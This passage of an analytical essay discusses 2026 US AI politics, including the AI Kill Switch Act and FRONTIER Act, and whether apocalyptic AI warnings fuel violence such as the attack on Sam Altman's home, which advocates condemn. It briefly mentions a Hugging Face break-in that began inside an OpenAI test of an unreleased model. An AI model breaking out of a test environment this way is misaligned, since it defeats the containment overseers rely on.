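Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about what to do. Republicans were less willing to regulate AI, though by 2023 most of them supported regulation. The researchers cite evidence that once an issue is polarised, voters tend to follow their party's leaders and pay less attention to the arguments. If that applies to AI, Trump's attacks could turn Republican voters against measures that many of their local officials supported.

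By December 2026 the national parties had moved apart. Republicans in Congress had mostly focused on supporting innovation, and Democrats promised safeguards when they took control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so voters angry about a nearby data centre would be counted together with voters afraid of extinction. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but they could think so for many reasons.

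The partisan divide over AI is still incomplete. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members joined. Earlier in the year, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left endorsed the same declaration on keeping people in charge of AI.

The parties have found it easier to agree on China. In late 2026, as Nvidia's chip sales drew attention, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Such restrictions might reduce the pressure on American companies to hurry, but they also suit a government that only wants to beat China. A vote for them is therefore poor evidence that a legislator worries about losing control of AI.

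### Asking for a measure

Several proposals were before American officials by December:

| Proposal | Supporters | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the government order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan rewriting it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
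| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Outlaw it permanently | Proposed |
| Amodei's principles | Anthropic | Require tests, outside evaluators and waiting periods | An outline, not a bill |

The Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of a warning about AI turned into a proposed law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and had earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut these systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown after consulting other officials, and a company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. Legislators can support these provisions however likely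 they think extinction is.

Details also let people find mistakes. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. However, the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might not have covered the event that made it seem urgent. Congress can fix this by changing two definitions if it takes the time to review them.

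Specific proposals also create new opponents. The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagree mainly about whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws. Trahan would keep the stricter laws, and Obernolte has not accepted her changes. That dispute does not require either sponsor to take a position on superintelligence. Amodei's proposals had been specific since June, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The detail did not remove the suspicion that a company was writing rules for its rivals. A similar list from an organization with nothing to sell might have been received better.

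General alarm still helped to get these measures discussed. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. The break-in and Coxon's resignation drew attention to the problem, and the election may have created a favourable moment. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Legislators had not yet agreed on the main ideas for a law. Advocates who had spent the previous years drafting clauses were better prepared for that negotiation than those who had only tried to frighten officials.

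## Alarm, despair and violence

Most people who come to fear advanced AI support a law, join a campaign or do nothing. Critics worry about the rare person who decides that laws are too slow and that somebody has to stop the AI companies by force. They also worry about people who give up hope.

Jordyn Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the case about violence. Set out as premises, her argument is:

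1. Campaigners and company heads say that AI may bring about the end of humanity.
2. Some listeners believe them.
3. People who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are readier to support or commit extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply.
4. A few of these believers turn to violence.
5. Less apocalyptic language would therefore reduce the violence.

Abrams leaves open whether the warnings are true. Her argument is about their effect on the people who hear them, so it could hold even if the danger were real.

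### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. Security staff put the fire out, and nobody was hurt. The same morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he told guards there that he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a document listing AI company executives. Court filings describe writings in which he warned of "impending extinction".

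California prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported his plea in May, with a possible sentence of 19 years to life on the state charges. Federal prosecutors have charged him with using explosives to destroy property and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. On 8 July, ABC7 San Francisco reported that his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was set for 19 August. He had not been tried or convicted at that point.

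Officials and the defense explain the attack differently. An FBI official called it planned and targeted, and the US Attorney promised to treat it as domestic terrorism, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder".

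Authorities attributed the firebombing of Sam Altman's house to hatred of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have played a part, but SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) also quotes him as writing that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Within days of the firebombing, there was also gunfire at the house.

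### From believing to acting

The experiments with articles and talks found that some people come to believe the warnings. The weak point in the argument is the step from belief to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans, equivalent to about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. If that belief led one in 100,000 of them to commit an attack each year, there would be 1,000 attacks a year, far more than the United States records from terrorists of every kind.

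A critic can answer that many of those people expect God to bring the end, so they have nobody to stop. Someone who fears AI thinks a few companies are causing the danger, and can find out who runs them. Movements that accuse particular people of causing terrible harm are therefore a closer comparison. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by an advocate who denounced the April attack, discusses two. The environmental movement has been large for decades, and its few "ecoterrorists" have mostly committed arson and spiked trees. Tens of millions of Americans think abortion kills a child, and a handful have bombed clinics or murdered doctors. Such beliefs very rarely lead to violence, but in a large enough movement they sometimes do.

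Researchers who study extremism also separate belief from action. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as different processes, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some who act had no strong opinions beforehand. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of millenarianism, compared groups whose expectation of the end was linked to violence. Some of these groups were attacked by outsiders, and some believed they had a duty to overthrow the existing order. Groups she called "fragile", including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, turned violent when internal troubles and outside opposition threatened their ultimate goal. Many peaceful groups also expect a catastrophe, so the expectation alone cannot explain the violence.

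The fragile groups are the most worrying comparison for AI risk advocacy. A person who thinks humanity has three years left and sees governments refuse to act may feel that the only goal that matters is becoming unattainable.

One attack cannot show that this happens. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have fixed on something else in a world without AI, since people often build delusions from whatever their society is talking about. But mental illness doesn't rule out an ideological motive. Emily Corner and Paul Gill found mental illness in about a third of terrorists who acted alone but in very few members of terrorist groups. The lone actors who were ill planned their attacks about as rationally as those who were not. Moreno-Gama may also have had influences unrelated to AI. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reported that he had talked with the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech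 CEOs", a reference to the killing of a health insurance executive.

Abrams's other examples are less similar than they first appear. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, mainly feared that technology would destroy human freedom. The Zizians, a small cult-like group from the fringe of the rationalist community, did fear AI, and Abrams links them to six deaths. But the dead included a landlord, a border patrol agent and the parents of one associate, rather than people building AI. The Islamic State used prophecy to justify killing and ordered its followers to kill, and no AI safety organisation does either.

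Some heads of AI companies also talk about AI in this way. Altman once described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us", a remark that Techdirt collected with several others, and Abrams adds similar statements by Musk. Company heads may even provoke more anger than campaigners, because they describe the danger and keep building the technology. If such language causes violence, campaigners would not remove the cause by softening theirs, because the public would still hear the message from OpenAI.

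Abrams accepts this and directs much of her advice at the companies. She wants them to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism" and rely on "facts and not fear". This is good advice against exaggeration, but it does not help someone who honestly believes that AI has a 25 per cent chance of ending in disaster, because even a calm statement of that belief is frightening.

### What advocates reply

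Advocates condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI also had to explain its connection to the suspect, who had used its public chat server. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had flagged one of them as ambiguous and given him a warning. The group said he had held no role and attended no events.

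PauseAI rejects all illegal activity, and Stop AI's rule of non-violence covers property as well as people, but such rules cannot control everyone. The advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence* had phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about a former leader of Stop AI who had disappeared after indicating that he might turn violent.

PauseAI also argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, since without them desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the April case is poor evidence either way, because the accused had found the group and a moderator had cautioned him, but he had never taken part in its campaigns.

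Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* raises an objection that condemning the attack does not answer. Many advocates are sympathetic to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. The newsletter argues that if a harm is large enough, a consistent utilitarian should accept extreme means of preventing it once petitions have failed, and patience with democracy becomes "a moral abdication".

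Yudkowsky's main answer is that violence could not prevent the catastrophe. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay published after the attack, he argues that no executive, researcher or company is essential to AI development. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips it had been using. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death without saving anyone. In the earlier calculation, unlawful violence does not reduce the risk, so a larger possible loss does not strengthen the case for it. Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help however certain the diagnosis.

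He adds that violent movements lose public sympathy and fail. The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, but those campaigns were for independence or a new regime rather than a particular policy. A reader's comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues that combined experiments in which people read about protests. Non-violent protests increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For violent protests, the estimate was a fall of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. Violent protesters therefore seem to lose the benefit of peaceful protest, but the experiments do not show that they make their cause less popular. Attempted murder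 might repel people more than a violent protest does.

Some readers disliked an argument that seemed to treat terrorism as merely inefficient, and wondered whether Yudkowsky would approve of an attack that worked. He referred them to an older essay, where he argues that people are so prone to self-serving reasoning that they should distrust any conclusion that a terrible act would serve the greater good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that advocates focus on the futility of violence because it is the less obvious point, and that nearly all of them also consider violence immoral. The Dossier's objection therefore applies only to a utilitarian who accepts no moral rule against killing and believes an attack would work.

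Advocates also insist that people who sincerely believe in a danger should say so. Critics sometimes accuse them of "stochastic terrorism", meaning rhetoric that makes an attack by some unpredictable listener likely. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that no movement can restrain every disturbed person. If people had to stay silent because someone might attack, any such person could decide what everyone else may discuss, and journalists could not safely criticise Altman either. This is a reason to accept warnings about AI, but people can give those warnings without calling executives murderers. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Andy Masley urged caution in describing particular people, and compared the problem to how people talk about abortion.

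### Yudkowsky's airstrike passage

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, is a harder case because he openly called for force. He proposed shutting down all the large computing clusters on which companies train AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and tracking every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, a proposal that readers discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article.

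Techdirt summarised Yudkowsky's proposal as "data centers should be bombed", and quoted LeCun calling such rhetoric "dangerous and unethical". The summary leaves out the agreement and the governments that would enforce it, so a reader could take it as a call to attack any data centre. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, focused on the nuclear risk. It is closer to the original than Techdirt's summary because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, although he was asking governments to risk a war rather than choose one.

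In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant state force, which people can predict and can avoid by obeying the rules, just as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. He said he had mentioned airstrikes because a treaty needs real enforcement, and because wars can start when one country fails to see what another will fight over. He denied ever proposing nuclear strikes on data centres and said conventional missiles would be enough. A reader then reminded him of a spoken remark imagining a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. He replied that he had forgotten the remark and that it had never been a policy proposal, but he said of its phrasing, "I recant and apologize."

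Calling for a law is different from calling for mob violence, but the law could still be unjust. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed the agreement. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a strike without that authorisation could be unlawful. A strike on a country with nuclear weapons could also kill far more people than any lone attacker could. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea, for example, would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than he does could reasonably refuse to accept it.

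The passage is weak evidence for Abrams's argument because Yudkowsky was addressing governments. But someone who hears only that an expert wants to bomb data centres gets a more dangerous message than the one Yudkowsky wrote.

### Anxiety and resignation

Warnings of extinction may also harm people who would never become violent. Someone who expects to die within ten years might sleep badly, leave college or stop saving for old age. Anxiety is different from resignation, though, since an anxious person may campaign harder.

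The direct evidence about AI is limited. In a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, published by Alkhalifah and colleagues in 2024, more than nine in ten reported a fear of death connected with AI. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that warnings caused the fear. Johanna's fearful article made readers slightly more eager to engage with the subject, and Hou and colleagues' excerpts reduced readers' trust in testing. Neither study followed its readers long enough to see whether their mood or plans changed.

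Research on climate change is more extensive but has a similar weakness. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-six per cent agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond. If the same is true of AI, governments might relieve some of the anxiety by acting, whatever campaigners' tone. But some of these young people had lived through floods and heatwaves, so the survey cannot separate the effect of warnings from the effect of those events.

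Hopeless language sometimes comes with advice to keep trying. In April 2022 Yudkowsky told readers of LessWrong that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI and should try to "die with dignity", by which he meant continuing to work for small improvements in the odds. It is uncertain whether readers can accept both the despair and the advice, but the 2013 survey that Pinker cites as evidence of resignation suggests that many people could. About half of respondents agreed with the resigned statement about looking after their own, and almost 80 per cent agreed that people needed to transform their way of life to create a better future, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.
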